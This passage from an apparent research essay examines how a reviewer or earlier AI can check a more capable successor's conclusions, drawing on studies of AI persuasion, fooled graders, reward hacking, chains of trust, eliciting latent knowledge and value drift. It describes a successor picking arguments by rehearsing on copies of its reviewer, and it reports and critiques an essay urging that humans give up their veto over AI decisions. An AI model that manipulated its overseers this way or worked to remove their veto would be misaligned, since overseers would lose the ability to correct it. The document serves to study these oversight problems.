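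If the man's assistant is as capable as the attacker, it can predict the effect of each message just as well. After a while it may notice that the errors all favour the same theory. An assistant that knew everything the attacker knew could correct for the selection completely, because the attacker could not predict which way any message would shift its opinion. In practice, the assistant sees only the messages that the attacker chose to send, and it may be unable to tell a biased selection from an honest discussion that naturally leads to the theory. A reviewer in an endorsement test is worse off, because it is usually less capable than the successor.

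A simpler filter could flag anything an honest speaker would be unlikely to say. It would also flag new ideas, since honest people sometimes change their minds in surprising ways. Philosophical progress would then depend on which statements the filter had been trained to treat as likely.

### Experiments on persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation about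 something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can say. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised for about eight hours with the AI that had beaten them and still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, and the AI then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were inaccurate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise reports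 that factual richness appeared to be a main source of AI persuasion in earlier experiments, while studies of messages tailored to individuals gave conflicting results.

These participants were ordinary people discussing politics. A trained reviewer who checks an argument claim by claim should do better, but one who receives 37 claims and has time to check only 12 has a similar problem.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 language models as graders of mathematics solutions and found that persuasive wording influenced all of them. The models frequently gave inflated marks to wrong solutions, even though mathematics has correct answers that a grader could check.

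Suttle and Lillis studied legal questions without an agreed answer, which are closer to the hardest cases for an endorsement test. They chose 15 appeal cases that had divided the real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 configurations of language models acted as judges. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time if the judge had ignored the quality of the arguments. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge.

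Some of this influence is legitimate, because a good judge should respond to a better argument. In all eight head-to-head comparisons, an advocate did slightly better when it had first seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. Most of the differences were too small to be significant on their own, but together they suggest that the content of an argument mattered as well as its style.

### Asking for the opposite conclusion

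A developer can ask the successor to argue for the opposite conclusion as well as it can, then show that case to fresh copies of the reviewer. Suppose 90% of copies accept the 80% policy after reading the case for it, but 85% of other copies reject it after reading the case against it. The verdict then depends mostly on which case a copy read. If only 10% of those other copies reject the policy, the agreement is much more informative.

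Suttle and Lillis ran a similar check. Each judge first decided the cases without hearing any arguments, then saw the same facts with an argument for the other side, written by the most persuasive advocate. Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed only 7% of its verdicts when it was allowed to reason at length. Qwen3-32B, also with reasoning on, reversed 93%. A developer would learn almost nothing from Qwen3-32B agreeing with a successor after hearing only the successor's side.

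A reviewer that reads both cases together can still be swayed by their order. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, between 11% and 58% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. The judge that changed 58% of its verdicts, a version of GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, had seemed the hardest to persuade when it heard both sides, because stronger advocates gained so little from it. Yet it reversed 82% of its verdicts after hearing an argument for one side, so it had probably been close to guessing in the two-sided trials. A developer should therefore present the cases in both orders and check that a reviewer that seems independent can tell a good argument from a bad one.

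The opposite-conclusion check can still mislead. The successor may argue the other side half-heartedly, so a different system should write that case too. Some questions are balanced, so even a good reviewer would find both cases persuasive. The check also misses mistakes that the AIs share. In the hedonium example, the argument for the new design would convince the AIs and the argument against it would not, so the result would look excellent.

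### Other safeguards and their limits

The developer can give separate copies of the reviewer different arguments for the same conclusion, to see how much the verdict depends on one presentation. If the developer draws each argument at random from everything the successor wrote, the 86.7% in the invented example falls back to 2%. But a successor that searches privately could submit only arguments it expects to work. A true conclusion may also have only one good argument, as some theorems have only one known proof, and a random draw would usually miss that argument.

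A reviewer can also work on the question alone before it hears the successor's case. If it writes down its answer and main objections, the developer can see exactly what the successor changed and ask the reviewer to explain why. It is less clear whether the reviewer should see its earlier answer again. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a generous allowance for reasoning reversed 11% of its verdicts when it saw only the facts and the opposing argument, and 55% when the same argument came as a reply to its own earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency of AI models to agree with their users. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning effort moved the other way, from 19% to 6%, so a developer would have to measure the effect for its own reviewer. A reviewer that has already settled on an answer may also be slower to accept an advance it would never have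 thought of.

Limiting contact makes it harder for the successor to overwhelm the reviewer. The developer can cap the length of the successor's case and the number of claims in it, and prevent the successor from rehearsing on copies of the reviewer. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, limits removed the AI's advantage, but it was still about as persuasive as the coached elite debaters. Tight limits may also exclude a sound argument that needs many steps, or leave the reviewer too little room to ask questions.

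The developer could ask human reviewers to reread the case after a few months, without further contact with the successor, and say whether they still accept it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This doesn't prove that the original changes of opinion were mistakes, because people forget good arguments too. A delay wouldn't help with a preserved copy of an AI predecessor, which doesn't change while it waits.

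A reviewer can also fix its criteria before it hears the case. For the 80% policy, it might require that a calculating proposer never gain by offering less than half, and that the developer choose which records of past offers count. The successor then cannot persuade the reviewer to relax the criteria partway through. But if it knows the criteria, it may try to satisfy them instead of reaching a good conclusion. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, and the trained model produced faulty programs that also passed the tests the human judges wrote. The developer could keep some of the criteria secret to make this harder.

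The criteria may also be wrong, and the successor's advance may be to show why. A reviewer that had required every meeting to end in a deal would have to reject the 80% policy, which sometimes leaves both sides with nothing. The successor could propose changing that requirement, and a fresh copy of the reviewer could judge the change without knowing which recommendation it would help.

### Where argument ends and manipulation begins

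To decide what these safeguards should keep out, a developer needs some idea of which kinds of influence are legitimate. People can manipulate others even with rational arguments, although a common view is that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's ability to reason while honest argument engages it. Suppose Anna and Bob are discussing abortion, and Anna knows facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her position. She uses only true premises and valid reasoning but withholds those facts. She has engaged his reason, but she may still have wronged him by controlling the information he had to reason with.

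Whether a speaker manipulates a listener by leaving out facts depends partly on what the listener could expect of the speaker. People expect a barrister to leave out evidence that helps the other side, but they don't expect this of their doctor. A developer should therefore tell both the successor and the reviewer whether the successor is acting as an advocate or as an adviser. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and gives the selective use of facts as an example.

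The persuasion experiments are hard to classify for a similar reason. An AI that makes 37 claims may persuade listeners more than one that makes 12 because it gives them more relevant points to consider. Listeners may instead be treating the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, a shortcut that has little to do with truth. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct.

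Another approach is to judge an influence by its result, and to count it as illegitimate if it leads the reviewer away from the conclusion it would have reached by thinking well. This would cover the months-long philosophical conversation in which no single message was improper. But applying the test requires knowing where good thinking would have led, and idealised versions of the reviewer may disagree about that. The conclusion the reviewer would reach alone is a poor substitute, because people usually think better when they can learn from others.

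A more practical rule is to ask whether the reviewer would still accept the argument if it knew how the successor had chosen it. A reviewer should become less confident if it learns that the successor tried 100 arguments on a copy of the reviewer and kept the only one that worked. Good teachers also try several explanations and keep the one their students follow, but they discard any explanation they think is wrong, however convincing the students find it. The rule would let a successor choose the clearest of the arguments it had checked and believed. It would also allow the argument for the new hedonium, because the AI that discovered it was sincere and had nothing to hide.

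## How a reviewer comes to reject a sound advance

A reviewer may reject a sound advance even when the successor can show it anything. The reviewer may lack the concepts the argument uses or the time to check it, or it may fully understand the conclusion and find it repellent.

A reviewer that lacks the concepts or time to judge a conclusion should return no verdict, but it may instead mistake an unfamiliar idea for a wrong one or treat an unchecked claim as false. If the decision has a deadline, returning no verdict stops the successor just as a refusal would.

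A developer can often find the cause of a rejection by asking the reviewer to restate the argument and apply it to a new case. A reviewer that has understood the 80% policy for an offer of 40 should be able to find the limit for an offer of 30. A reviewer that lacks the concepts will probably get this wrong. One that is short of time will get it right, but will list claims it hasn't checked and will make progress given another week. A repelled reviewer may restate the argument correctly, find no false step, and still refuse, and extra time is unlikely to change its answer.

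### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess provides some evidence about missing concepts. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) investigated whether AlphaZero used concepts that human experts lacked but could learn. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that might correspond to chess concepts, without choosing the concepts in advance, and collected positions that illustrated each one.

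The researchers then filtered the candidates, first by testing whether a student network could learn each concept from examples. The student was a copy of AlphaZero saved before training had finished. It chose the fully trained program's preferred move less than 20% of the time, so it had plenty to learn. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter, which looked for concepts that were new to human chess, removed 27.1% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

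Four grandmasters studied some of the surviving concepts. They solved a set of positions unaided, saw the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. The journal PNAS published the study in March 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

The sample was small, with only four grandmasters. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how far the grandmasters came to agree with the program. This is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero has shown its strength by winning games.

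### What a teaching requirement throws away

The first filter resembles an endorsement test in which the developer trains the predecessor further. A developer could use the same method by training a copy of the predecessor on examples of the successor's judgement and counting an idea as an advance only if the copy learned it.

Schut and colleagues reasonably discarded concepts that the student couldn't learn, because they wanted ideas they could teach to people. In an endorsement test, the same filter might discard the advances the developer most wants. It isn't clear how many of the 976 discarded chess concepts were too hard for the student and how many it already knew. If it already knew nearly all of them, the filter lost little. But if one in ten was a sound idea too hard for the student, the filter discarded about 98 advances and kept at most 24.

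A student can also fail because the lesson was bad. Examples alone may not teach an idea that depends on two others the student hasn't learned, and teaching those two first might work. The developer could pass the idea through reviewers of intermediate ability, though this has its own problems. A failure to learn should therefore count as "no verdict", at least until the developer has tried other ways of teaching the idea.

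A teaching requirement can also lead a reviewer to accept an unsound conclusion, because the student learns by imitation and can pick up a bad habit as easily as a good one. If a successor had drifted towards punishing people who make low offers, a copy of the predecessor trained on the successor's decisions would probably learn to punish them as well. The training would show only that the successor's behaviour was regular enough to learn. Chess researchers can test a new idea by playing games with it, but a developer has no equivalent test for a new idea about fairness. The developer would therefore at least have to ask the trained copy for its reasons and show them to an untrained copy.

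### Work that takes years to check

People can often check an answer much faster than they could have found it, as with a sudoku. Redwood Research points out that this isn't true of some of the work developers would most like to hand over. In fields that depend on philosophy or messy conceptual reasoning, a checker needs much of the context that the work itself required. Checking a project that would have taken people several years might also take several years, or at least many months.

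The speed of AI systems makes the problem worse. Redwood Research considers systems that work about 50 times as fast as people, so they could do about four years of human work in a month. If checking that work took a person as long as doing it, the review would take about four years, and by then the system would have done another 200 years' worth. Critics and other aids could speed up the review, but Redwood Research doubts that they would bring large gains in every field that matters.

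Giving a reviewer more time doesn't always help. Redwood Research notes that in philosophy, people can't get a highly accurate answer just by putting in much more effort. A review could last for years without reaching a verdict. A reviewer that must decide within a month will have to rely on shortcuts, such as whether the argument is clear, its style is familiar, and its conclusion sounds plausible. An unusual advance is likely to do badly on all of these.

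### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have faced the same problem and partly solved it. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof filled about 300 pages and depended on enormous computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. The journal published it in 2005. If it had required certainty, it would have rejected a correct proof.

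Hales had meanwhile started rewriting the proof for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and definitions by fixed rules. He and a large team finished in 2014, after about 11 years. A sceptic who trusts the proof assistant, which many people have examined, now has to check only that the final statement and its definitions mean what they should, and need not repeat the referees' work.

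AI systems may be making this kind of checking much faster. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to company figures reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to write it in formal language and verify it.

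A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant. Many manuscripts included proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. But a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

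OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction affected by the same error. The company said it had found the problems in an internal audit. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Most of the remaining manuscripts have not had an independent review, so the small share withdrawn, three out of 722, is little evidence of how many others contain errors.

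Outside mathematicians have not yet judged most of the results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them, and that major results usually need months or years of expert review. A single team of referees spending six months on each of the 372 groups of results would need 186 years. Some mathematicians praised the release as a breakthrough, while others objected that OpenAI had dumped hundreds of unreviewed papers on them at once. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with the company.

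Two early reactions show how a reviewer might reject such work. Melissa Lee described them in an article for The Conversation, which 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises in Russian. One of her senior colleagues tried to read a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him, but found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, about one of the most prominent results. It called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite or share as a proof without a full expert audit.

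Lee's question to GPT-5.6 Sol was close to an informal endorsement test, because it asked an earlier OpenAI model to judge a later one's work. Nobody yet knows whether either result is sound, so we can't say whether these were false rejections. The colleague objected that he couldn't follow the text, but he would have the same trouble with a correct proof that was badly written. A proof assistant doesn't need a readable text, so it could establish that the theorem is true even if no mathematician could learn anything from the proof. Mathematicians would still have reason to complain, since they want to understand results well enough to build on them.

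### Why formal proof does not settle questions of value

A proof assistant takes the axioms and definitions as given. This rarely troubles mathematicians, because they mostly agree on the standard axioms, though they still have to judge whether a theorem's assumptions are reasonable and whether the result matters. But people who disagree about values often disagree about the axioms themselves.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) mentions a case from population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. According to totalism, the best population is the one with the most total welfare. Under critical-level theories, adding a person is good only if that person's welfare is above some minimum, called the critical level. Suppose a successor must choose between a small, very happy population and a huge one whose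 members have lives barely worth living. The numbers below are invented, and the critical level is 5.

| Population | Welfare of each person | Value according to totalism | Value according to the critical-level theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 billion | 950 billion |
| 2,000 billion | 1 | 2,000 billion | −8,000 billion |

Totalism favours the huge population. The critical-level theory rates it as much worse than having no people at all, because each person falls four units short of the minimum. A proof assistant could verify every number in the table, but a reviewer would still have to decide which column to use. Two successors using different columns could submit flawless proofs of opposite recommendations.

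A mathematician who dislikes a theorem will usually accept it once the proof has been thoroughly checked, but a moral philosopher may reject a premise because the conclusion is so hard to believe. Totalism, for example, implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with very good lives. Parfit called this "the repugnant conclusion", and many philosophers regard it as a reason to doubt totalism, though some accept it. So a reviewer that finds no error in an argument but still rejects its conclusion isn't necessarily being irrational, because its repulsion may be evidence that a premise is wrong.

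Formalising a moral argument could still save the reviewer work. It would show every premise the conclusion depends on, and the reviewer could then say which ones it rejects.

### The Last Judge

Repulsion is hard to interpret because people also feel it towards real improvements. Yudkowsky discussed this problem in his 2004 essay on extrapolating what humanity would want. Programmers who built an AI to carry out those wishes might still worry that they had made a mistake. He considered letting them look at the predicted outcome before they irrevocably started the AI. They could also appoint a tolerant, broad-minded "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and return a single bit that would let the AI proceed or stop it.

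Yudkowsky asked whether the past should "have a veto over the future". He imagined people from the America of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad to learn that slavery had ended. Others would be horrified that federal law had imposed this on every state. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that. He thought something about the distant future was guaranteed to horrify people today, because things would get better.

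He still thought the programmers should trust nothing until they had seen it work better than they did, so they should first verify that the AI was much better than they were at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He left open whether this would require a Last Judge.

An endorsement test gives the reviewer the successor's argument, whereas the Last Judge sees the outcome. This can make a large difference. An abolitionist in 1800 who saw only a mixed marriage might refuse at once. If he started from his own belief that black people have the same natural rights as white people, someone could ask him why the right to choose a spouse should be an exception. He might still refuse, but he would have to give up a belief or admit that he had no reason. Seeing the outcome also helps, because a reviewer can approve a series of plausible steps without noticing where they lead. A developer could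 show the argument to some copies of the predecessor and the outcome to others. If most copies accept the argument but reject the outcome, the developer has found a conflict within the predecessor's standards that needs investigating.

Another weakness is that the judge's verdict is a single bit. A 0 could mean that he saw a catastrophe, didn't understand what he saw, or disliked people's clothes. If a reviewer has to explain its refusal, the developer can examine its reasons.

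Choosing a tolerant judge may not be enough. In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, al-Qaeda terrorists are building a powerful AI and worry about their own mistakes. If they needed a Last Judge, he would advise them to surround the judge with safeguards, because they might be tempted to interfere if they discovered that everyone would end up an atheist. The terrorists would consider their judge fair-minded, just as other developers would consider theirs.

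Even a good judge could face a choice with no obvious answer. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that lets infants develop in whatever direction their own minds lead, so that they never become human in the ordinary sense. The judge would see the grieving parents, read a thoughtful philosophical defence of the policy, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down. He didn't expect this to happen, but admitted he would get some predictions of this kind wrong.

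### The case for giving up the veto

Some people conclude that humans should eventually lose the power to refuse. In a 2026 essay, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments. The essay's reason is that such systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. It was a personal guest post, written during a visit to Forethought, a research organisation.

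Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future shaped by a sensible compromise between moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that an unguided future under human control would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If so, people who vetoed handing over control would lose more than 99% of the possible value. These guesses depend heavily on the view that the best futures contain vast numbers of happy digital minds.

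The essay compares a human veto over a wise AI to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. When the two disagreed, Carlsen would nearly always be right. The essay adds that people correct the moral errors they don't mind correcting, so those that remain tend to be the ones they most resist giving up. A wise AI's most valuable advice would therefore often be the advice people most wanted to reject. The suffering of wild animals may be an example. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people would ignore an AI that told them to take it much more seriously.

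But a veto is meant for changes that aren't progress. The chess comparison assumes that Carlsen is trying to win. If someone might have bribed him to lose, his employer could reasonably want a way to stop him. A beginner would be a poor judge of when to step in, because a deliberate blunder and a brilliant sacrifice can both look like giving away the queen. The beginner's weakness is a reason to find a better reviewer, but not to leave a player who may have been bribed unchecked.

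The argument about remaining errors has the same weakness, because people resist monstrous advice as well as advice that would correct their deepest mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer refuses 60% of advances and 95% of conclusions that come from drift. If 90% of the successor's conclusions are advances, about 85% of the refused ones will be advances, and the veto does a lot of harm. If only 30% are advances, about 21% of the refused ones will be, and most refusals are correct.

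Bentham's Bulldog largely accepts this. The essay recommends handing over control only after people have strong evidence that the AI systems aren't secretly pursuing other goals. The systems should also be good at philosophy, have stable preferences, avoid locking in their current values, and have made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company. If all this were established, a veto would probably prevent more good than harm. But a developer with such strong evidence would need an endorsement test much less. Readers who commented on the essay at Forethought mostly questioned whether such evidence could be obtained. One objected that it would be difficult to solve alignment and verify that the solution was robust and permanent. Another asked for the most recent moral truth anyone had discovered, with evidence that it was one.

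Bentham's Bulldog suggests measuring AI systems' philosophical ability by asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better than the best humans, but also expects a good system to hold some moral views that people don't hold. The philosophers would therefore have to recognise good reasoning behind conclusions they rejected. If they could do that reliably, they would also be much better than most people at reviewing a successor.

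Bentham's Bulldog also argues that rejecting change can't keep human values as they are, because over very long periods they will drift unless someone locks them in. Locking them in would be terrible, as it would have been if the ancient Egyptians had locked in theirs. But people can let their values change and still refuse particular changes. A reviewer in an endorsement test does this unless it rejects nearly everything.

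The two sides may also disagree about what counts as an advance. Suppose there is an objective moral truth that nothing the predecessor cares about would support, however long it reflected. A reviewer that refused to act on this truth would not be making a false rejection, because an advance has to be better by the predecessor's own standards. Someone who believed in objective morality might still consider the refusal a disaster. Another reader asked why an AI aligned with human values would endorse a morality different from ours. Bentham's Bulldog answers that our idealised selves would care about anything objectively valuable. If that is right, every moral truth is also an advance by the predecessor's deeper standards, and a good enough reviewer could in principle come to accept it.

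## Passing a conclusion through a chain of intermediate versions

When a predecessor can't follow its successor's argument, the gap in capability between them may be too wide for a single review. A developer who has kept the intermediate versions could have each version judge only the next one. Eleven versions in total would require ten reviews, each by a system only slightly less capable than the one it judges.

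The developer could pass the argument itself down the chain. Version 11 would explain its conclusion to version 10, which would put it in simpler terms for version 9, and so on down to version 1. If version 1 can follow the simplified argument, it can endorse the conclusion in the ordinary way. But some arguments can't be made that simple, and each retelling may drop a condition or hide a weak step. The developer could instead ask each version only whether it trusts the next one's judgement. Version 1 would then defer to version 11 without seeing the argument, because it trusts version 2, which trusts version 3, and so on up the chain.

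### Armstrong's chain of AIs

In an unpublished 2007 paper, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain based on trust. In *Chaining God* (Armstrong 2008), a message introducing the paper to a mailing list, he assumed that AI systems could improve themselves far beyond anything people can imagine. He argued that neither a single wish nor a more complicated goal, such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, would be enough to make the most advanced AI, which he called a "GodAI", friendly to humans. Instead, he proposed a chain of gradually less intelligent AIs, from the GodAI down to people, that would check the GodAI's trustworthiness at every step. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong said that this reduces the hard problem of friendliness to the somewhat easier problem of trust.

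The wiki article *AGI Chaining*, by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, summarises the procedure. People begin with an AI they can understand and trust. That AI verifies the next one, which verifies the one after it. Each improvement must be small enough for an AI to understand the successor it creates. An earlier version by Alex_Altair adds that an AI stays at its own level after producing a successor, so that it can still communicate with those below.

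Armstrong thought that humans are clueless at predicting the consequences of a moral system but skilled at judging whether those consequences are acceptable. The GodAI would therefore predict the consequences, and people at the bottom of the chain would say whether they wanted them. He called the procedure "political" because the result depends on what people decide along the way and how they decide it. He also called it imperfect because it aims for a very good outcome that doesn't kill anyone, not for the best one.

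According to TerminalAwareness and colleagues, Armstrong listed several ways the chain could fail. If any AI says that it or another AI is untrustworthy, people should gather diagnostic information and restart the chain from scratch. They should also restart it if it passes its checks but behaves badly. If it resists being shut down and they can't force it, they can only negotiate. After repeated failures, people may have to accept a less intelligent AI or one they can't trust, though they will at least have done some safe research. If the chain breaks and nobody notices, "we're probably doomed".

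The chain has major drawbacks even if it works as intended. Supervision at each level slows development, and every restart goes back to an AI simple enough for people to understand. Under the earlier wording, there is a further delay because the top of the chain cannot act until the bottom consents. Armstrong also thought the chain was unlikely to produce anything close to the best possible future, since it would learn only from present human values.

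### Handing decisions to a later self

The links in a chain can also be people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, is mainly about getting an AI to report what it knows. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond. If someone steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras, the video will look normal, so the owner needs the AI to tell her that the diamond is gone. The report concentrates on "narrow" questions like this, which people already understand and which have unambiguous answers. Whether a plan would be good for the distant future is not a narrow question, so an appendix suggests a way to guide the AI without asking it that question.

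Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock its owner's door tonight. It predicts two versions of her tomorrow, one for each choice. By asking narrow questions, she learns that one version will have eaten and the other will have missed a meal, so she would rather let the one who has eaten make her decisions. The AI then predicts whom that version would choose to decide for her, and repeats the process many times. Anyone in the sequence could also choose somebody else, or a machine, if she thought it would decide more wisely. Eventually the sequence should reach someone wise enough to judge the distant future, and the AI takes the action that this person would like best. Nobody in the sequence has to judge someone much wiser than herself. Each person judges the next by what happened to that person, whereas a reviewer in an endorsement test judges the successor's arguments.

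The AI could not predict the opinions of distant future people in detail, but the researchers hope it won't need to. It could keep people safe, acquire resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to work out what they want. This assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI competes for influence, that waiting does them little harm, and that the people involved are basically reasonable.

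People must also be able to grow wiser without interference. The report gives the example of a woman who watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. She can't find anything wrong with how she reached this decision, so every step in the chain would pass the endorsement test. The report suggests also considering the other advertisements she might have seen, among which she had no strong preference. Almost all the resulting versions of her would dislike the paperclip plan, so the AI should distrust the version who likes it.

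This remedy can backfire. Suppose people reason well only in ordinary air, and most other gas mixtures would slowly drive them mad. If the AI averaged over many possible atmospheres, it would conclude that madness was the normal result of reflection. The researchers would therefore let the AI overrule the average if it has evidence that a particular situation is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. The AI might shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly.

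A developer could borrow the averaging idea by training several successors from the same predecessor, with small differences in their data, and distrusting any conclusion that only one of them reaches. That might expose an accident in one training run, but not an influence common to all the runs. A protected environment is also harder to define for an AI, which has no long history of living under ordinary conditions.

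The proposal also assumes that there is a way to get honest answers from the AI. Friedl (2026) proves in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no method of training by feedback that depends only on the AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. The AI may instead learn to give answers that people would judge to be true. Such a method might still usually work, and the proof doesn't cover methods that examine the AI's internal workings. The Alignment Research Center offered its chain to illustrate why narrow questions might be enough, not as a finished plan.

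### How errors add up

A chain can be much less reliable than its links. If each of ten independent links is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per link, all ten are right about 90% of the time. To be 95% sure of the whole chain, a developer would need each link to be right about 99.5% of the time.

The links may not be independent, since the versions descend from one another and probably share weaknesses. If each of ten links is right 95% of the time, the chance that all are right ranges from 50%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if they always fail together. Shared weaknesses raise this chance, but they also make later versions less likely to notice an earlier mistake.

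False rejections accumulate too. If each of ten reviewers has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound successor, and every rejection sends the developer back to the start, as in Armstrong's scheme, about 40% of sound chains will have to start over.

Adding more links makes each step smaller, but it also gives the developer more chances to make a mistake. The figures in the table are invented, based on a total gap of 10 units and a chance of misjudging each step equal to 0.5% times the square of its width. The last column adds a 2% chance of error to every review, however small the step, for causes such as a badly recorded test.

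| Number of links | All correct, if only the width of the step matters | All correct, with an extra 2% chance of error per link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 77.6% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 65.1% |

In the last column, five links are best and twenty are worse than two. The benefit also depends on small steps being much easier to judge than large ones. If the chance of error were 5% per unit of width, one review of the whole gap would be right 50% of the time, and ten smaller reviews would all be right only 60% of the time.

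### Small shifts in the same direction

A chain can also end badly even when every reviewer follows its instructions. Suppose two parties must again divide 100 units. Version 1 demands 50 as its fair share and would refuse a successor that demanded more than 55. Each version accepts a successor whose demand is within one unit of its own. If every new version demands one unit more than the last, version 11 will demand 60, which version 1 would have refused. More accurate reviewers would not prevent this, because every reviewer has followed the rule. If the other party's AI has gone through the same process, the two demands will total 120, as in DiGiovanni's example of successors locked into incompatible demands.

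Chance alone would rarely cause this. If each shift were equally likely to go up or down, version 11 would typically end up about three units from version 1, and all ten shifts would go up in only one of every 1,024 chains. A common cause makes it much more likely. For example, a developer who rewards each version for the units it wins may push every version to demand slightly more.

The way a version chooses its successor can also introduce a consistent bias. If it picks the candidate that looks most trustworthy out of many, it may get the one that is best at looking trustworthy. *Eliciting latent knowledge* mentions a similar problem, where a person's favourite delegate may be unusually likely to choose badly, and suggests that she might prefer to spread the choice over several people.

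### Comparing the last version with the first

The obvious safeguard is to compare version 11 with version 1 directly. If both state their demands as numbers, version 1 can refuse because 60 is above its limit of 55. The developer could also set this limit in advance for the whole chain, instead of allowing one unit of change at every link.

But an advance may also be far from where version 1 started. Version 11 might demand 60 because its side contributed 60 of the 100 units, and version 1 can accept that reason once it is given. If version 11's reason came from a theory of bargaining that version 1 couldn't understand, version 1 couldn't tell an advance from ten small steps of drift, and the developer would face the same gap the chain was supposed to bridge.

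Armstrong's division of labour could partly avoid this problem. Version 1 may not understand the theory, but it can understand a prediction that two systems using the theory will often meet and leave all 100 units undivided. But it would have to trust the prediction, and an unfamiliar outcome might repel it even if the outcome was good, as Yudkowsky feared would happen with his Last Judge.

The developer could also have versions review successors that are more than one step away. If each version also had to stay within one unit of the version three places before it, version 11 could demand at most 54. Drift would still continue in a longer chain, though more slowly, and each additional review would have to cover a wider gap.

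### Whether correction can outpace drift

People can often correct a bad choice later, but the calculation with ten links treats any mistake as fatal. By that standard, the Alignment Research Center's proposal looks hopeless. Someone who chose well whom to trust on 99.9% of days would have about a 69% chance of getting through a year without a mistake and less than a 3% chance of getting through ten years. The center's researchers accept that small errors could derail the process, but consider the risk reasonable and essentially inevitable. People's everyday choices already affect who they will be tomorrow, so their hope of reaching good conclusions always depends on what the center's report calls a "bucket brigade".

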